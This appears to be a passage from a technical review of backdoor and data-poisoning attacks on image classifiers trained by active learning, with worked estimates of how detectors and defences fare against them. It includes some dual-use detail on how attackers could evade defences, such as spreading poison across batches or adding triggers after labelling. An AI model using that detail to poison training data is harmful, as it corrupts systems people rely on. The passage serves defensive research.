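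Grouping the images makes the inspection more effective. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* suggests showing each cluster as a mosaic of small pictures or as a single average image. In one example, the mosaic for a cluster labelled "speed limit" clearly showed stop signs with stickers that looked like yellow notes.

Averaging images reveals a bright mark in a fixed place but not faint noise. Suppose 50 images carry noise that changes each pixel by 5 brightness levels out of 255, and each pixel's brightness normally varies between images with a standard deviation of 60 levels. A pixel's average over the 50 images would still fluctuate by about 60/√50, or 8 levels, which is enough to hide the noise.

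The developer also knows when each label arrived. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* distinguishes between a training set that starts clean and is poisoned later, and one that may be poisoned from the start. The second is harder to defend because the developer has no examples known to be clean. An active learner with a carefully checked seed set is in the first, easier case.

That developer could train one model with the newest batch and another without it, then reconstruct a trigger for each class in both. If the trigger for one class were much smaller in the model trained with the new batch, the developer would suspect that batch. This method compares each class with its own earlier result, so it could work even with two classes. But ordinary retraining also changes trigger sizes, so the developer would need several clean cycles to learn how much they normally vary.

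### Counting the classes in a batch

A simpler check is to count how many images in a batch belong to each class. If the learner drew *Q* images at random from *C* equally common classes, each class would appear *Q*/*C* times on average, with a standard deviation of

√(*Q* × (1/*C*) × (1 − 1/*C*)).

In a batch of 100 images from ten classes, the average number of images per class is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. ALA placed about 45 poisoned images of one class in such a batch. Even with no other images of that class, the count would be nearly 12 standard deviations above the average.

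An alarm set at 20 images would go off by chance for a given class in about 0.2 per cent of batches. A run with ten classes and ten cycles would have roughly an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

The check works less well against other attacks. The table shows the approximate excess over the expected count if all classes are equally common. In the dirty-label rows, the attacker relabels randomly chosen images.

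| Attack | Batch | Classes | Expected count | Excess | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALA, 45 poisoned images | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 13.5 |
| Dirty-label, 1% of the batch | 1,500 | 10 | 150 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Dirty-label, 5% of the batch | 1,500 | 10 | 150 | 68 | 5.8 |
| Dirty-label, 1% of the batch | 1,500 | 43 | 35 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Clean-label, added after the query | 1,500 | 10 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

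An intruder who adds triggers after the query and leaves the labels alone doesn't change the count at all.

Real batches are also uneven without an attack. A model that confuses cats with dogs will query many of both, so the developer needs a baseline from earlier batches instead of the random-draw formula. Suppose previous batches of 100 contained 18 cats on average, with a standard deviation of 6. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average would go off at 36 cats. It would catch an attacker who put 45 poisoned cats in one batch but miss one who added 10 to each of several batches. The added cats would also gradually raise the baseline.

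Nearly all of ALA's poison arrived in the first batch, which makes this worse because the developer has no earlier batches to compare it with. To spread the poison across batches, the attacker would need repeated access to the pool and would have to tune new images to each retrained model.

### Why clean accuracy is a poor alarm

None of the three direct studies of backdoors in active learning reports results from these detectors. Mendez and Zhi et al. measured stealth only by clean accuracy, while Sanchez Vicarte et al. also ran the test with human annotators.

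Stable accuracy on clean images is no evidence that a model is safe, because an ordinary test set contains no triggered images. One of Tran and colleagues' backdoored models classified 92.6 per cent of clean images correctly, about the same as a model trained on clean data, but assigned 99.8 per cent of triggered images to the target class.

Checking accuracy after each batch makes more sense against attacks that aim to lower accuracy than against backdoor attacks, which try to avoid a drop on clean data. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes the first use, in which the developer rejects new examples if training on them lowers accuracy on clean validation data.

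Active learning can also mask a small drop in accuracy caused by poisoning. If a batch's clean examples raise accuracy by 2 points and its poisoned examples lower it by half a point, the developer sees an improvement of 1.5 points. Developers with few labels usually have small test sets too. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a loss of one point could easily be due to chance.

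### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run the four detectors inside an active learning loop. An experiment could start with Mendez's set-up for CIFAR-10 and attack it by adding a white square to images and giving them false labels, by placing ALA's tuned images in the pool, and by adding triggers to correctly labelled images after the query. The number of poisoned images in the labelled set should range from about 5 to 500, since the original detector papers mostly used hundreds or more.

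After each cycle, the experimenter would run all four detectors and record how many poisoned images each one found and how many clean images it flagged. For the two methods that delete training examples, the experimenter would also retrain on the remaining data and measure attack success again, because a detector that misses a few poisoned images may still have removed enough to stop the attack.

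Two control runs without poisoned data would measure the conflict between selecting novel examples and detecting anomalies. One run would select examples by uncertainty and the other at random, with the same number of labels. If the detectors flagged many more clean images in the first run, the extra false alarms would be a drawback of using them with active learning.

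## Which defences fit the active learning loop, and what do they cost?

Some defences detect poison already in the labelled set. Others keep poison out of the pool or the queried batch, or limit what a model can learn from it. Researchers have tested hardly any of these against a backdoor in active learning, so the best available estimates rely on how each defence works and what the attack studies measured.

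### Who supplied the data?

A developer can record who supplied each example and when. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* names time stamps and provenance records as ways to identify training data that is free of poison. These records require no extra labels. A developer who finds one poisoned image can also use them to check everything else from the same account.

The developer can also use the records to limit how many images each source supplies. If each account can supply at most *c* images to a queried batch, an attacker with *s* accounts can get at most *s* × *c* poisoned images into it, however uncertain the model is about them. With a limit of two images per account, an attacker with five accounts could get at most 10 into each batch and 100 into ten batches. If the limit of two applied to the whole run, the total would be at most 10. Under this limit, an attacker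 would need 25 accounts to get all 50 of the images that ALA planted in its CIFAR-10 attack into training.

A limit on the data taken from each source works only if identity checks stop attackers from opening accounts freely. It suits photographs uploaded by thousands of customers better than scans from one hospital, where it would discard most of the useful data. It does not protect against dishonest annotators or intruders. No published experiment seems to measure how well source limits work in active learning.

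Limits on model queries mainly slow an attacker down, as the Double-Cross figures showed. Screening the queries may also help. Miller and colleagues argue that a service can easily spot someone probing a model with random inputs, even if the queries are spread across many bots that send only ten each, because the inputs look unlike any real class. But a Double-Cross attacker sends real photographs with faint noise, which would be much harder to tell from ordinary use.

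### Rank the pool with a private model

ALA's main weakness is that its images lost their advantage when Zhi and colleagues ranked the pool with another model, even one that differed only in its random starting parameters. The most promising defence is therefore to train a second model from a new random start, keep it out of every product and public service, and use it only to rank the pool.

In the CIFAR-10 attack, ranking images with a second, private model would cut the expected number of poisoned images in the first batch from about 45 to less than one. This requires no extra labels and would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since a second model trained on the same data should be about as good at finding useful images. The developer needs the original training data and an extra training run. Averaging the uncertainty of several private models would take more computation, but an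 attacker who stole one of them could no longer predict the ranking exactly.

An insider who can copy the private models defeats this defence. Müller and Böttinger's feature collision attack probably defeats it too if the private model uses the same public feature extractor, because the attack doesn't depend on the classifier. Double-Cross tunes its trigger to the public model, but nobody seems to have tested whether a private model would still select its images.

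### Mix the query strategies

An attacker who knows the query strategy can prepare images that it is likely to select. A developer can make the selection less predictable by picking some images with one strategy and some with another.

Miller and colleagues tested this with a two-class linear classifier that started with five labels per class, queried one example at a time and retrained after each label. The attacker knew the labelled data, the pool and the current decision boundary. Before each query, the attacker added one example to the pool that lay exactly on the boundary and whose correct label would improve the classifier as little as possible.

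The developer's alternative to uncertainty sampling was maximum expected utility, which picks the example whose label should most improve predictions across all the data. The learner used this strategy with probability *p* and uncertainty sampling otherwise. The researchers ran ten trials on artificial data with two features and ten on MNIST images of the digits 5 and 6.

Pure uncertainty sampling gave the best results on the digits without an attack but the worst under attack, because the learner then selected the planted example every time. The mixed strategies became more accurate under attack as *p* rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and all performed about equally well without an attack. Pure random choice withstood the attack but learned less well without one. Pure expected utility improved fastest at first but settled on a poorer boundary, partly because it picked too many examples from one class.

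This is good evidence for mixing against that attacker, but the test favoured the defence. The attacker chose examples with low expected utility, which the second strategy avoids. An attacker who expected the mixture could look for examples that score well under both strategies. The attack also aimed to lower accuracy and had no trigger.

Random choice is a safer partner because an attacker can't tune images to it. Suppose a share *r* of a batch of *B* images comes from random choice and the rest from an uncertainty ranking, and poison makes up a share *ρ* of the pool. In the worst case, poison fills every ranked place, so the expected number of poisoned images is at most about

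(1 − *r*)*B* + *rBρ*.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 50 poisoned ones, and the developer chooses half of a 100-image batch at random. The bound is then 50 + 0.25 poisoned images, which guarantees nothing because the attacker planted only 50. To limit the first batch to about 10 poisoned images, the developer would have to choose 90 per cent of it at random.

The guarantee is even weaker over a whole run, because poisoned images not selected in the first batch stay in the pool and can be selected later. Keeping the expected total of poisoned images selected to 10 over ten such batches would require choosing about 99.5 per cent of the images at random, leaving almost none for active learning to select.

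Mixing in random picks helps more if poisoned images don't fill the top ranks. ALA got about 45 poisoned images into a batch of 100. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, the top 50 places would hold about 22 of them. That might still be enough for a weak backdoor, since ALA reached 30 per cent attack success under margin sampling with about 18 poisoned images. The accuracy lost to random choice also varies, from several points in Settles's example of sorting sports postings to nothing in the CIFAR-10 attack.

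Zhi and colleagues propose randomising or combining query strategies but did not test this. Judging by their figures, switching between uncertainty formulas would probably achieve little. A developer who picked entropy, least confidence or margin at random for the first CIFAR-10 batch would still select 73 per cent of the poisoned images on average, or 36 of 50. For the defence to work, the strategies need to favour different kinds of images, as those based on uncertainty and variety do.

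Evidence from outside active learning supports making defences unpredictable, though the attacks tested had no trigger. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports an experiment with 4,601 emails in which the defender filtered out part of the training data. An attacker who knew a fixed filter's threshold could place all the poison just inside it. Choosing the threshold at random from several values gave higher accuracy than any single threshold, even when the attacker knew the possible values.

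### Sample across the whole range of uncertainty

*Robust Active Learning* (2021) introduces a query strategy called density-based robust sampling with entropy, or DRE. It calculates the entropy of every pool example, sorts the values into 50 intervals and picks examples at random from each. This is meant to give the queried batch roughly the same mix of easy and difficult examples as the pool.

DRE is designed to protect against altered test inputs rather than backdoors, so it combines its queries with adversarially robust training. It has no step for finding poisoned training data, and there seem to be no published tests of it against backdoor attacks.

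DRE should still work against ALA's selection trick. If each interval contributes in proportion to its size, every image has the same chance of selection, whatever its entropy. A batch of 100 from a pool of 10,000 would then contain 0.5 poisoned images on average. But random selection gives the same protection, and DRE, like random selection, no longer favours uncertain images. Its adversarial training might weaken a noise trigger, as it did in the Double-Cross test, while lowering clean accuracy somewhat.

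### Cap each class

All clean-label poison images belong to the target class, so a developer could limit how many images of one class enter the labelled set per batch. The limit has to use the annotators' labels rather than the model's predictions, because ALA's pool contained only images that the model had originally misclassified.

If the cap is 20 images per class in a batch of 100, ALA's first batch would contain about 50 images of the target class before the cap is applied, 45 of them poisoned. If the developer keeps 20 of these at random, about 18 will be poisoned, which might again be enough for a weak backdoor.

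The cap would therefore weaken the backdoor but not prevent it, and the developer would set aside 30 labels they had paid for. The cap would also slow learning about any class that is simply difficult. Inspecting the surplus images would be better than setting them aside, because almost all of these images would be poisoned. An attacker can avoid the cap by planting fewer images in each of several batches.

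### Protect the files after annotation

No defence that works through selection can stop an intruder who edits images after annotation. Cryptographic hashes can detect these edits. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. The developer stores one hash of each image when it enters the pool and another of the image and its label when the annotator returns them, then checks both before training.

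If an intruder adds a trigger to 15 images in a batch of 1,500, comparing the images' hashes reveals 15 mismatches, even when the trigger is invisible and the labels are correct. Most of Mendez's experiments assume that an attacker can make such changes. Hashing requires no labels and very little computing. Since resizing an image also changes its hash, the developer has to do any resizing before hashing. The hashes should be stored on a separate system, because an intruder who can rewrite them can hide the changes.

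An even simpler precaution for developers who use an outside labelling company is to keep their own copies of the images, accept only labels from the company and attach those labels to their own copies. The company then can't add a trigger to the training images. It can still falsify labels, including with FLIP, and a hash wouldn't reveal this because it only detects changes made after it was computed.

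### Pay for second labels where they matter most

Having a second annotator label every image doubles the annotation bill. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes label sanitisation, a cheaper approach that sends only suspicious examples for relabelling. One version, for a type of linear classifier, looks for suspicious points far from the decision boundary.

A useful way to find suspicious images is to rank them by how strongly the returned label contradicts the prediction the active learner recorded before the query.

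This ranking would make it harder for an insider to plant an effective backdoor with false labels. Mendez's dirty-label attacks usually worked best on the images the model had classified most confidently. If those predictions were correct, false labels on these images would contradict the model most strongly, so the developer would check the most effective poison first. An attacker could instead choose images the model was less sure of, but the backdoor would usually be weaker.

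Checking the labels that the model contradicts is less useful early in a run, because a model trained only on a seed set may contradict many honest labels. A random sample of examples should therefore also get a second label. Neither check reveals clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

If the checks expose a dishonest supplier, the developer can delete everything that supplier labelled and retrain from trusted starting parameters, since continuing to train the existing model may preserve the backdoor. The loss of data can be severe if the training set is small and that supplier labelled much of it.

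### Separate clean and poisoned examples during training

DLP, the method of Ying and Wu, trains a clean model on a poisoned dataset without asking annotators for any new labels. It has three stages:

1. Train briefly on all the data. Treat the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest entropy as poisoned, and a similar number with high entropy, taken from every class, as clean.
2. Train the model to increase its loss on the supposedly poisoned examples, so that it unlearns the trigger.
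3. Keep the labels of the supposedly clean examples, remove all other labels and continue with semi-supervised training, which learns from labelled and unlabelled data together.

On CIFAR-10 with a standard dirty-label attack, brief training gave a clean accuracy of 75.5 per cent and an attack success rate of almost 100 per cent. Unlearning cut attack success to 0.1 per cent but reduced accuracy to 61.2 per cent. The final stage restored accuracy to 93.1 per cent, with attack success at 0.2 per cent. DLP also removed a clean-label backdoor with a wave trigger of the kind ALA uses. On data without poison, it reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points.

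These results come from a dataset of 50,000 labelled images, at least 10 per cent of them poisoned. The next table shows the results when Ying and Wu changed the number of images in the two groups.

| Share put in each group | Images per group | Clean accuracy, 10% poisoned | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Attack success, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 87.3% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.1% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
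| 10% | 5,000 | 93.9% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

The defence worked poorly with 50 images per group. At the standard setting of 1 per cent, an active learner with 1,700 labelled images would get only 17 per group. If five of the 1,700 images were poisoned, at least 12 of the 17 that the defence tried to unlearn would be clean. Larger groups would not solve the problem, because a group of 500 would include at least 495 clean images.

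DLP also discards almost all the labels, which are the most expensive part of an active learning project. The large pool of unlabelled images could partly make up for the lost labels in the third stage. However, Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning poisoned the unlabelled data, so outsiders who supply the pool would gain another way to attack the model. Ying and Wu acknowledge that DLP hardly works against attacks with several target classes.

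### Let many models vote

Voting limits the influence of each poisoned example. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a method that trains many models on random selections of the data and counts their predictions for an input as votes. It uses the top class's lead over the runner-up to calculate how much poisoning the prediction is certain to withstand. If the lead is too small, the method gives no answer.

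The method needs to apply random selection only to data that may be poisoned, so it can use provenance records to identify that data. Suppose a developer has a trusted seed set of 1,200 labelled images and 500 queried images, five of them poisoned. If each model trains on the whole seed set and a random 50 of the queried images, it has about a 59 per cent chance of training on no poisoned images (0.9⁵). Most of the other models train on only one, so the majority of models are likely to give the clean prediction even on inputs with the trigger.

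But each model then trains on only a tenth of the labels that active learning chose, and the developer has to train perhaps a hundred models. The certificate also fits active learning poorly. It holds only up to a set number of changed training examples, and one poisoned image in an early batch can change which images the learner queries in every later batch. A few planted images could therefore alter far more of the training set than the certificate allows for.

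### A guarantee designed for active learners

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, prove a stronger guarantee that does cover active learning. Their method shows that a prediction is correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a share *η* of the *m* examples in the dataset. A voting certificate shows only that poisoning could not have changed the prediction, which may still be wrong.

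The method starts with a class of possible classification rules for two labels and assumes that one of them is exactly right. It then works as follows:

1. Take the examples one at a time, and query a label only if the remaining rules disagree about the example.
2. After each label, drop every rule that has made more than *ηm* mistakes on the labels queried so far.
3. At the end, classify a new input only if all the remaining rules agree on it. Otherwise, abstain.

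The true rule disagrees only with corrupted labels, and there are at most *ηm* of those, so the learner never drops it. If all the remaining rules agree on an answer, that answer is correct, because the true rule is one of them.

Suppose the examples are 1,000 parcels in order of weight, and the true rule is that the first 500 are "light" and the rest "heavy". The attacker can falsify 1 per cent of the labels and marks parcels 501 to 510 as "light". A learner that fits these labels exactly puts the cut-off after parcel 510 and gets ten parcels wrong. The robust learner keeps every cut-off that conflicts with at most ten labels, from the one after parcel 500 to the one after parcel 520. It abstains on parcels 501 to 520, where these cut-offs disagree, and classifies all the others correctly.

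The number of labels it needs grows roughly as

*θηm* + *θd*,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* measures the flexibility of the class of rules, and *θ* measures how quickly disagreement spreads as rules move away from the true one. In the parcel example *θ* is 2, so the first term is 2 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 20 labels. At 10 per cent corruption it would be 200. Balcan and colleagues point out that the attacker could corrupt the first *ηm* labels the learner asks for, so it saves many labels only when *η* is small.

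The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. For a linear classifier with *d* features and evenly spread data, the share of inputs that the learner can classify is at least

1 − *π*√*d*(2*η* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small allowance for limited data. With nine features, 1 per cent corruption and an *ε* of 0.1 per cent, this is just over 80 per cent. At about 230 features the bound reaches zero, and an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The learner may do better than the bound, but nothing in it promises that.

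Deep networks cause a more basic problem because they are so flexible that two networks can both fit nearly all the labels and still disagree about almost any new image. The learner would then query and abstain on nearly every image. For each candidate answer, it would also have to find the network that makes the fewest possible mistakes, which ordinary training can't ensure.

The guarantee against wrong answers holds for every input if its assumptions are met, so a stop sign with a white square can never make the learner wrongly answer "speed limit". But the attacker may be able to make the learner abstain, because the bound on abstentions covers only inputs like those in the clean data, and triggered images are different.

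Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee more under the same assumptions. If a rule that relies on the trigger fits the data well enough that it could be the true one, the labels alone can't rule it out. A developer can apply the same principle by sending an input to a person when several separately trained networks disagree about it. This carries no guarantee, because all the networks might have learned the same trigger.

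### Priorities for a small labelling budget

Consider a team that can afford 5,000 labels, in ten batches of 500, and adds outside data to its pool. The evidence supports starting with the measures that use no labels:

1. **Secure the data.** Record the source of every image, limit each source over the whole run, store hashes separately and accept only labels from annotators. The case for these measures rests on how they work, without experiments in active learning, but they are cheap and hashing covers attacks that detectors may miss.
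2. **Rank with a private model.** Train it from a new random start. This has the best experimental support against ALA, and the main cost is computing time.
3. **Look at every batch, one class at a time.** At five seconds an image, 500 images take about 42 minutes. This also covers the class counts, which would expose ALA's first batch.
4. **Spend about a tenth of the budget on second labels.** In each batch, that pays for 25 images whose labels most strongly contradict the model's predictions and 25 chosen at random. A team that relies on a single outside labelling company should do this before anything else except securing the data, and should use a different company for the second labels.
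5. **Choose some of each batch at random.** A fifth would be a reasonable start. It guarantees little against a backdoor, but it gives the team a fairer sample for judging class counts and label errors.

The team can wait to use DLP and voting until it has many thousands of labels. With only a few hundred, both would remove much of the benefit of active learning, and nobody has measured how much protection they give at that scale.
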